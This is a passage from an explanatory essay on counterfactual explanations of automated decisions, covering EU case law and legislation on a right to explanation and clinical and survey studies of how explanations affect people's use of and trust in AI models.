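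Suppose a bank lends if income minus twice debt is at least £20,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores £10,000, so she is £10,000 short. Suppose also that the search can change only her income, measures money in thousands of pounds, and counts a £10,000 raise as a distance of 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the search returns a raise of £5,000, which would not get her the loan. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it returns £9,500, and with $\lambda = 1$ it returns £9,950. As $\lambda$ increases, the result approaches £10,000 but never reaches it, so the bank has to round it up. Without rounding, an applicant who got exactly the raise returned with $\lambda = 1$ would still be £50 short.

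She could also pay off debt, or do some of both, so the result depends on how the bank compares a change in income with a change in debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people:

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k \in F} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k = \mathrm{median}_{j \in P}\Bigl(\bigl|X_{j,k} - \mathrm{median}_{l \in P}(X_{l,k})\bigr|\Bigr)$$

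$F$ is the set of inputs, $P$ is the set of people in the data, and $X_{j,k}$ is the value of input $k$ for person $j$. MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which for debt is the median gap between each person's debt and the median debt. If five people owe £6,000, £8,000, £9,000, £11,000 and £30,000, the median is £9,000 and the gaps are £3,000, £1,000, £0, £2,000 and £21,000. The MAD is the median of these gaps, £2,000. If the largest debt were £300,000 instead, the MAD would still be £2,000, but the standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, would rise from about £8,700 to more than £100,000.

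Let the MAD of income be £10,000. The table gives the distance of three changes that would each get the applicant her loan, for two possible MADs of debt.

| Change | Distance if the MAD of debt is £2,000 | Distance if the MAD of debt is £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £10,000 more | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Owe £5,000 less | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Earn £5,000 more and owe £2,500 less | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The closest counterfactual is to earn £10,000 more if the debt MAD is £2,000, but to owe £5,000 less if it is £10,000. The advice switches when the debt MAD passes £5,000, even though the applicant and the lending rule stay the same and only the spread of other people's debts changes. That spread is a poor measure of how hard a change would be for her, since paying off £5,000 means clearing half her debt whatever other people owe. Wachter and colleagues call this distance "a sensible first choice" and say that users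 should refine it for each task.

Dividing by the MAD puts pounds, years and exam marks on a comparable scale. On Wachter et al.'s law-school data, an unscaled distance led to a negative grade average. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce advice about only a few inputs. In the first column, any mixture of the two remedies is further away than extra income alone. If the bank squared the scaled changes before adding them, the closest answer would be to earn about £8,620 more and owe about £690 less, which is harder to explain and to act on.

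The formula fails when more than half of people have the same value for an input, such as the number of past bankruptcies. The MAD is then zero, so the company has to choose another scale.

With a neural network, the search may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the closest solution, and they suggest offering the others as alternatives. They tried the method on a network that estimates diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. For each woman, they looked for changes that would give a risk score of 0.5. One woman would score 0.51 if her plasma glucose were 158.3 and her two-hour insulin level 160.5, with the other six inputs unchanged.

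The phrase "without opening the black box" in the paper's title refers to the recipient, who gets an explanation without seeing inside the model. The company still has to run the search on its own model. The search is efficient because a neural network's output changes smoothly enough with its inputs to calculate which way to adjust them.

### Advice that people cannot follow

The closest counterfactual may be useless as advice if it requires a change that is difficult or impossible, such as raising one's income by a third or becoming younger. Wachter and colleagues answer that a company can consider how easily each input can be changed, and can give several different counterfactuals so that at least one may involve something the person can change. They add that a counterfactual about a fixed input still shows what the decision depended on. An applicant who learns that she would have got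 the loan at a different age can't change her age, but she may want to contest the decision.

A harder problem is that one change can bring about others. To earn more, the applicant may have to change jobs, and a lender might count a short time in the job against her. The formula doesn't account for this, because it treats each input as independent. Wachter and colleagues reply that a company can calculate the effect of several changes together, and that an accurate causal model would be very difficult to build and to explain to a layperson. They also argue that independence is a sensible assumption for finding mistakes in the data, since a typing error in someone's income doesn't alter anything else about her. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as a way to contest decisions, but it is much weaker when they are used as advice, because an applicant who changes jobs in response to the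 bank's letter bears the risk that the letter left something out.

Researchers can fool image classifiers with nearly the same search used to find counterfactuals. They look for a change to a picture that people can barely see but that alters the label. Wachter and colleagues suggest that this works because the altered picture lies slightly outside the range of real images. They say counterfactuals need more research before anyone can rely on them for images.

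The bank also decides which counterfactuals to mention. Many combinations of extra income and lower debt would get the applicant her loan, and a bank that wanted to avoid disputes could pick the one she is least likely to question. Offering a varied set, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, makes this harder, but it conflicts with their claim that counterfactuals protect trade secrets. For example, the bank might tell the applicant that she would just qualify with £10,000 more income, or with £5,000 less debt. If she knows that the rule is a straight-line formula in income and debt, she can work out the whole rule from those two facts, including the cut-off. A few counterfactuals would reveal far less about a network with hundreds of inputs. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the tension when they assume "reasonable limitations" on how many counterfactuals a company must give.

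Wachter et al. wanted companies to provide counterfactual explanations on request for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human had taken part. A company would have to calculate the counterfactuals when it made each decision or keep a copy of the model it had used. This was a proposal for good practice, and no law required it. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since brought the law closer to the proposal.

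### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit-information agency that calculates the probability that a person will meet their payments and passes the result to lenders. A woman whom the court calls OQ asked SCHUFA to give her access to information and to erase data. She complained to the regional data-protection authority in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the actual decisions, in which case Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA.

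On 7 December 2023 the CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a score that is too low leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so.

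This removed much of the barrier that Wachter and colleagues had seen in the law's narrow scope. A score that a bank nearly always follows now falls under Article 22, even if a bank employee signs off on the decision. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody objects. But the court gave no number for "strongly". A lender that uses the score as one consideration among several, and often lends despite a low one, may well fall outside the ruling. An applicant would struggle to tell which kind of lender she was dealing with, because she can't see how often its staff depart from the score.

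### Dun & Bradstreet: a right to an explanation

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company objected that the information was a trade secret, and in October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled against it.

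CK still had trouble finding out what had happened. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the operator had refused her because of an assessment that suggested the opposite. The City of Vienna nevertheless declined to enforce the order because it considered that the company had told her enough.

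She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what information the company had to give her. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

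On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. The court reasoned that people can't fully use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them.

Wachter and colleagues had failed to find this link in the text. They and the CJEU relied on the same page of the same guidelines, which tells companies to find simple ways to describe their reasons or criteria, but not necessarily to disclose the full algorithm. Wachter and colleagues took this to be about the system in general, while the court applied it to an individual's case.

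But the court did not accept the expert's approach. It held that a company can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complex its model is, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used. For a credit profile like CK's, the court said, the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

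That is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The wording is permissive, so other forms of explanation may also be acceptable, and the national court makes the final assessment. But the wording gives companies a way to comply without making a large network's inner workings understandable. Wachter and colleagues had warned that a law requiring those workings to be understandable could rule out many standard methods.

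A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision just by claiming that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. If it thinks so, it must give the protected information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's case by case. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a trade secret.

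### Newer laws on credit and AI

The GDPR right still depends on Article 22, so it doesn't cover decisions in which a person plays a real part. Two newer EU laws cover some of those decisions.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects |
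| Who must explain | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a scoring agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles applied, and the result | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably without effect before 2 December 2027 |

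The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives applicants rights whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if an officer makes the final decision. An applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. She exercises these rights under the national law that implements the directive.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the developer's role is to supply the information the deployer needs. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It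 therefore matters most for decisions outside consumer credit in which a human takes part, such as a manager's choice from a ranked list of job applicants.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and moved the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. This amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that provisions the amendment doesn't address keep their old dates. Formally, then, the right has applied since August.

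Article 86 probably has no effect yet. It applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. If a high-risk system is in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act generally applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This includes every system used to refuse people today. On this reading, an applicant can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps not even then if the system stays the same. Organisations that use systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. One could argue that Article 86 already applies, because Annex III lists these uses and the legislators did not change the article.

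The delay does not affect the right that CK won, because the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in place (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). However, the GDPR itself may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, and the European Parliament was still considering them in August 2026 (Kowalski, *AI Act*, 2026).

### Legally sufficient and still unhelpful

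Górski (2026) and Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber (2026) criticised the assumption that an explanation that satisfies the law will help people contest a decision. The loan example shows how an explanation can do the first without the second. Suppose the applicant owes £5,000, but the bank has recorded £10,000. With the correct figure she would score exactly £20,000 and get the loan. If the MAD of debt is £2,000, the closest counterfactual is that she earns £10,000 more. The bank could send her a letter saying this and noting that it used her income and her debt, and it might well have met its duty to explain. The bank has her income right, so the letter gives her no reason to suspect a mistake. She would find the error only if she also asked to see the data, which the GDPR allows, or if the bank had mentioned debt in a second counterfactual.

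She also has few ways to check whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court pointed out that a right to information is worthless if a company can give false information. The CJEU answered that people can verify their own data through the general right of access, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached its real assessment if that differed from the one it described to CK. It did not require companies to give applicants a list of other people's scores like the one the expert had wanted. If such information is confidential, an authority or a court can examine it. An applicant who wants her explanation checked against the model may therefore have to start a formal dispute.

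Even a true explanation may not show that a decision was unreasonable. The applicant knows that £10,000 more income would have been enough, but she doesn't know why the bank counts debt double or whether that predicts repayment. It is also unclear what happens once she objects. Wachter and colleagues describe several possibilities: a person could decide afresh without the model, a person could decide taking the model's score into account, or the company could run the model again, with or without someone checking the data. If a person decides afresh, the reasons for the old refusal have no bearing on the new decision. The new decision is also not solely automated, so the applicant loses the protection of Article 22.

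### Which of the four harms the law can reach

The legal right belongs to the person whom a decision affects, while under-use, distrust and misuse mainly concern the person who uses the model. The law can therefore correct misuse only after it has happened. If a loan officer follows a score that rests on a mistyped income, an explanation may help the applicant find the error and have the refusal reversed. The right doesn't help correct mistakes in an applicant's favour, because someone who gets a loan through such a mistake has no reason to complain. It also depends on people being willing to persist. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

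None of these laws requires a bank to use a good model, so they do little about under-use. The Consumer Credit Directive could occasionally help. If an officer refuses an applicant despite a favourable score, the explanation might reveal that score, and the applicant could ask for a review.

Wachter and colleagues hoped that greater openness would make people more willing to accept automated decisions. The CJEU based the right to an explanation on people's need to defend themselves, so the right would apply even if explanations made people trust lenders less.

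The right is also a weak tool against bias. An applicant can't tell from an explanation of her own case whether the bank treats similar people from another group better. Finding out requires comparing results across many people, and a company can't easily compare ethnic groups, for example, if it may not process data about ethnicity. Developers of high-risk systems already had permission to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council extended this permission to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI systems.

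## Field studies of under-use: why people ignore models that would help them

The law can do little about a loan officer who ignores a model's accurate score. Critics of black-box models often assume that she ignores it because she can't see the reasons behind it. To test this, researchers need to know whether the model was right and whether she would have used the score more if she had understood the model. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where a later test can often show whether the doctor or the model was right.

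### Opaque tools at work

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer, or estimate the age of a patient's bones. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologist less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of questioning a result by relating it to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they left the results out of their decisions.

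All three tools were opaque, so opacity alone can't explain why only one department used its tool. Opacity seems to have created extra work that only that department took on. The departments also differed in their tasks and tools, and three departments are too few to tell which difference mattered. The observations don't show how often the ignored results were right, so ignoring some of them may have been good judgement.

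A hospital can get its staff to use an opaque model without explaining individual outputs. *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020), by Mark Sendak and colleagues, describes how Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a neural network that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. The team developed and tested the model on Duke's own patients and worked out with clinicians what it should detect. Nurses checked the scores and telephoned the doctors in charge, who made the final decisions. Sendak and colleagues helped to build the tool, and the study had no comparison hospital where staff also received explanations. Their account shows that people will use a model without explanations, but not whether explanations would have added anything.

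Testing a model on local patients matters because some models should be ignored. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, also supplies a proprietary sepsis model. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in a 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model missed most of the patients who developed sepsis, raised alerts for many who did not, and performed much worse than Epic had reported. A nurse who ignored one of its alerts would usually have been right, so this would not count as under-use. Explaining each alert would not have revealed the missed cases, because those patients set off no alert. Wong and colleagues found them by comparing the model's scores with patients' outcomes.

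Staff who use such tools every day care about more than the reasons for an output. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian surveyed radiologists who read scans remotely with a tool that looks for bleeding in the skull (*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*). Interpretability mattered to them, but so did false alarms, delays, and how well the tool fitted into their work. Outside medicine, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people at start-ups, established companies, a city government and an investment firm for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. Few of these organisations had built explanation tools, and those few had limited success in using them. They relied more on talking to the people who would use a model.

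### The same accuracy from a test strip and from an AI

Researchers observing a workplace can't tell whether people distrust a model because it is opaque or because they doubt its accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, kept accuracy fixed in a survey experiment with 372 Danish primary care doctors. Each doctor read descriptions of six invented patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the doctor estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a positive or negative result and answered again.

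For 193 of the doctors, the result came from a urine dipstick, a test strip they use routinely. For the other 179, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that combined the patient's medical history with the dipstick result. Huang and colleagues told both groups that their result would be positive for 80 percent of patients with an infection and negative for 60 percent of patients without one. A doctor who cared only about accuracy would have responded the same way to both.

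The dipstick moved the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI tool by 10.9. Much of the gap came from doctors who ignored the tool. About 34 percent of the AI group changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 7 percent of the dipstick group. The remaining doctors responded as strongly to a positive AI result as to a positive dipstick.

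They responded less well to negative results. With these accuracy figures, a positive result is twice as likely for an infected patient as for an uninfected one (80 percent against 40), while a negative result is a third as likely (20 percent against 60). The negative result is therefore stronger evidence and should change the estimate more. Huang and colleagues measured the response by fitting

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \delta\,\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} + \beta\,\log \mathrm{LR}$$

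Here $P_0$ is the doctor's estimate before the result and $P$ is the estimate after it. $\mathrm{LR}$ is the likelihood ratio, which is 2 for a positive result and 1/3 for a negative one. A doctor who weighs the evidence correctly has $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, and a $\beta$ below 1 means she gives the result too little weight. For the dipstick, $\beta$ was 1.07 after positive results and 1.12 after negative ones. For the AI tool, it was 0.87 and 0.55. The table applies these figures to a doctor who starts at 50 percent, where the $\delta$ term drops out.

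| Result | Correct estimate | Estimate after dipstick | Estimate after AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Results from the AI tool shifted this doctor's estimate by about 15 points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally informative. The mistake also affected treatment. After a negative result, doctors in the AI group were 38 percent less likely to drop a planned prescription than doctors in the dipstick group.

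Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Doctors learn that a negative dipstick of this kind rules out infection, but they had no such rule for the AI tool, even though they had the same accuracy figures. A short lesson on how to read the tool's results might have given them one, whereas an explanation of why it had cleared a particular patient would not have.

There is also some evidence that opacity itself put doctors off. After the six cases, Huang and colleagues asked the doctors, in an open question, what they had considered when deciding whether to use the result. Those who mentioned scepticism or a lack of transparency were more likely to have ignored the AI tool, while those who mentioned its accuracy or its additional data were more likely to have used it. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Denmark rarely holds individual doctors liable for such errors.

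But the doctors gave these reasons after they had ignored or used the tool, so "it's a black box" may sometimes have been a justification rather than a cause. The experiment also had no group that received an explanation. The AI tool was unfamiliar and hypothetical as well as opaque, and any of these could have made doctors cautious. Habits probably mattered too. Doctors who ignored the tool were more likely to work in clinics that held many consultations by telephone and few by email or video, although they prescribed antibiotics much as other doctors did.

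### When more information makes the decision worse

Later in the survey, the doctors judged three more patients after seeing both an AI result and a dipstick result. Huang and colleagues told some doctors that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result and told the others that it had not. Both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount, even though seeing the dipstick result separately should change nothing if the tool has already used it well.

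Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of infection. A positive AI result should raise this to 33 percent. If she then counts a positive dipstick as new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, her estimate rises to 41 percent, although the dipstick adds no information. In the experiment, doctors prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they saw a positive AI result with a redundant positive dipstick as when they saw the AI result alone.

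More than three quarters of the doctors said it was important to see the dipstick result separately, although fewer than 30 percent thought they could interpret it better than the tool. Giving doctors the transparency they asked for would therefore have encouraged them to count the same evidence twice. Feature attributions may carry the same risk, because they often list facts the doctor has already considered. A doctor who reads that a high score came mainly from a patient's fever may count the fever and the score as separate reasons for treatment.

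Professional radiologists made the same kind of mistake in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023). *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* reports that the radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, although information about the patient's circumstances did. These were errors in combining two sources of evidence, and understanding the model's reasons would not necessarily have corrected them. One remedy that Huang and colleagues take from this work is to have the AI handle the cases where it is accurate and doctors handle the rest without seeing its prediction, so that doctors don't have to combine the two.

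### Mistakes, control and the AI label

People may also abandon a model because they have seen it fail. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with pay that depended on accuracy. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human. The model was equally opaque to everyone, so opacity can't explain the difference. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a model's.

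*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even though they knew no more about how it worked. The size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. A loan officer might therefore be more willing to use a model if she could move its scores by a few points than if it gave her a list of reasons. If her adjustments usually make the scores less accurate, though, a tight limit would preserve more of the model's accuracy.

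The best evidence that perceived opacity contributes to under-use comes from a much less serious task, predicting which jokes someone would find funny. Michael Yeomans and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019), compared people with an algorithm at this task. The algorithm did better, even against friends and spouses. People still preferred recommendations from humans and thought a human's way of choosing was easier to understand. Describing how the algorithm worked made them more willing to rely on it. Understanding therefore had an effect of its own, but a bad joke recommendation does little harm, and a doctor has stronger reasons to ask whether a tool works before asking how.

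Labelling advice as AI-generated can also lower people's opinion of it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it attributed to an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. Human experts had written all of it, so the difference can't reflect how any model worked. The result suggests why comparisons between "AI" and "human" advice can overstate the effect of opacity, although rating advice lower is not the same as ignoring it.

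### Clinical tests with and without explanations

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to show people the same prediction with and without it. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, did this with 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries, who looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 sets of head scans. In separate sessions, each person read every case once without AI, once with an AI prediction alone, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan.

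Rejecting correct advice harmed diagnostic performance more than following incorrect advice did, and people who rejected correct advice tended to be very uncertain. The annotations reduced this under-use. They also improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Participants, especially non-radiologists, found annotated advice more useful than a bare prediction.

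Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises what appears to be the same study, as published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI's advice was right in 80 percent of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For a reader who would otherwise get 80 percent of such cases right, that would raise accuracy to about 88 percent. This gain includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it overstates what the annotations contributed. Reading time did not fall significantly, perhaps because readers had to check the marked areas.

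The finding that under-use did more damage depends partly on how accurate the advice was. With 50 cases and 80 percent accuracy, a reader has 40 chances to reject correct advice and 10 to accept incorrect advice. A reader who follows all the advice makes 10 mistakes, the same number as one who catches every incorrect prediction but rejects a quarter of the correct ones. With a less accurate tool, following incorrect advice could easily become the larger problem.

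Other clinical work also finds that doctors ignore a lot of good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. Participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and under-use was more common and more harmful than misuse. Committing to a diagnosis first may make people reluctant to change it, so the order in which a hospital presents information could cause some under-use.

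Explanations do not always increase use or accuracy. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a model that estimates the age of a fetus from ultrasound images and shows similar examples to explain its estimates. Adding the explanations did not significantly change clinicians' accuracy, trust or reliance, but the effect varied from one clinician to another. This variation matters for a hospital because an average effect near zero can hide the fact that some clinicians do better with explanations and others do worse.

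Two studies from 2026 had opposite results on whether explanations help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that in radiology, step-by-step explanations improved results by 7.2 percent compared with the same model's output without an explanation. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

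The form of the explanation probably accounts for some of this disagreement. An annotation on a brain scan shows a trained reader where to check for blood, so it provides evidence about the patient as well as the model. But a reader who sees that two ultrasound images resemble each other still can't check the age of the fetus. In the department where radiologists did use their tool, they had found their own ways to check its results, which may also explain why they used it.

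People may ignore a good model even when they can see its explanations. In *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022), radiologists agreed with a chest X-ray model only 46.4 percent of the time, although it was right on about 75 percent of the same images. If both figures count the same outputs, the radiologists must have rejected correct answers in at least 28 percent of cases. They all saw explanations, so the study can't show whether they would have rejected more without them. For several conditions, they also agreed more often with explanations of wrong predictions than with explanations of right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reviews research on misuse, which has found that explanations can make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. Explanations that reduce under-use therefore help only if they don't increase misuse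 by as much.

### Does demanding explanations cost lives?

Some critics argue that the demand for explanation itself causes under-use. If a hospital rejects an accurate model because nobody can explain it, patients lose any benefit it would have brought. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He concludes that without assurance of offsetting benefits, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" (quoted in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, 2023).

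The argument assumes that simpler models are less accurate. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach dispute this for many tasks. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) says that the difference in accuracy is often minimal for medical models that use structured data, such as test results and vital signs. A hospital can check this by testing both kinds of model on data from its own patients.

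Where black-box models really are more accurate than interpretable ones, Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy helps patients only if doctors use the model. Suppose doctors alone are right in 75 percent of cases, a black-box model in 90 percent and an interpretable one in 86 percent. If doctors follow the black box in a random half of cases and their own judgement in the rest, they will be right 82.5 percent of the time. If they instead follow the interpretable model in 80 percent of cases, they will be right 83.8 percent of the time, so the less accurate model helps more patients. But if they follow it in only 60 percent of cases, they will be right 81.6 percent of the time, and the black box is better. The interpretable model comes out ahead only if doctors follow it in more than about 68 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for the black box.

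Hatherley and colleagues argue that this could justify building interpretable models even if doctors' preference for them is a prejudice. The argument is sound for a designer who can't change how doctors behave, but weaker for a hospital that can train its staff, let them override the model or show them local test results, since these measures might get doctors to use the more accurate model. Nobody has shown that interpretability raises use by as much as the example requires.

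They also argue that the preference may be reasonable. A model that matches past diagnoses more accurately doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, because that depends on how doctors and patients respond to its outputs. The aspirin comparison doesn't account for this. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, but a model's accuracy measures only how often it gave the right answer. Some pathologists in an interview study that Hatherley and colleagues cite cared less about a tool's overall accuracy because they wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge for themselves. *Critical Engagement* makes a related argument for transparency, that doctors who can see a model's reasons can assess them as they would a colleague's and so improve their own judgement.

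A hospital could instead keep the accurate black-box model and add post-hoc explanations. Hatherley and colleagues doubt that this would help, partly because such explanations are approximate and partly because highlighting part of a breast scan gives a doctor little reason to accept a prediction she disagrees with. The brain-scan study suggests that they are too pessimistic about findings a doctor can verify by looking. Their objection is stronger for risk scores, because nothing in the image or the record can confirm the prediction yet.

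London argues convincingly against refusing every model that lacks an explanation. Doctors already use some of these models. Abgrall and colleagues describe a commercial index that predicts dangerous drops in blood pressure during surgery and has no straightforward physiological explanation. But London's argument applies only to models shown to work where doctors will use them. Doctors protected patients by ignoring a model like Epic's, and it would have been more useful to demand evidence that the model worked than reasons for its predictions.

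### How much under-use comes from opacity

The Danish experiment gives a rough upper limit on how much opacity contributed to under-use in one setting. About 27 percentage points more doctors ignored the AI tool than ignored the dipstick, a familiar test that 7 percent ignored. That gap combines any effect of opacity with the effects of novelty, the AI label and the lack of training. Opacity's effect could be larger than the gap only if something else about the AI tool made doctors more likely to use it and so offset part of that effect. No comparable estimate exists for banks or courts, where loan officers and judges may have less training in weighing test results and may never learn whether they were right.

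Opacity is therefore probably a partial cause of under-use. An explanation is most useful to a doctor who has reason to think the model works but is unsure about a particular patient, provided she can check what the explanation points to. It can't establish that the model works, which requires validation on local patients. A hospital that can afford only one should pay for validation, because without it nobody knows whether using the model more would help or harm patients.

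## Surveys and trust ratings: does explanation make people trust a model?

On average, explanations are associated with slightly higher trust ratings, but the link is weak. Some explanations lower trust, and sentences that explain almost nothing can raise it. A common assumption is that people distrust models because they can't see how they work, and would trust them more with an explanation. Some of the Danish doctors who ignored the AI tool made comments that support this assumption, saying that they were sceptical of the tool or that it lacked transparency.

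### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Their full report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for example by relying on its output or sharing personal data with it, because one expects it to work well. People rated their willingness from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing".

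Other researchers average the answers to several questions, so the score depends on which questions they choose. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) measured learners' trust in a grading system with four questions, including one about how well they understood how their grade was computed. An explanation could raise the average trust score by improving understanding, even if nobody trusted the system more.

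People's trust ratings can also differ from their behavior, partly because they may not notice how much they rely on a system. In the 47-country survey, only 46 percent of people were willing to trust AI systems. Yet 66 percent used AI regularly, and 66 percent relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23 percent (0.48 squared) of the variation in use. Use was also self-reported.

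### Is opacity the reason for distrust?

People in the survey seemed to doubt AI's safety more than its competence. About 65 percent thought AI systems were technically able to provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52 percent thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. Gillespie and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to see which beliefs best predicted trust.

| Belief or experience | Strength of its link to trust |
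|---|---|
| Current laws are adequate, and institutions will use AI in the public interest | 0.62 |
| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 |
| The person understands AI, can use it and has had some training | 0.11 |
| AI carries risks | −0.08 |

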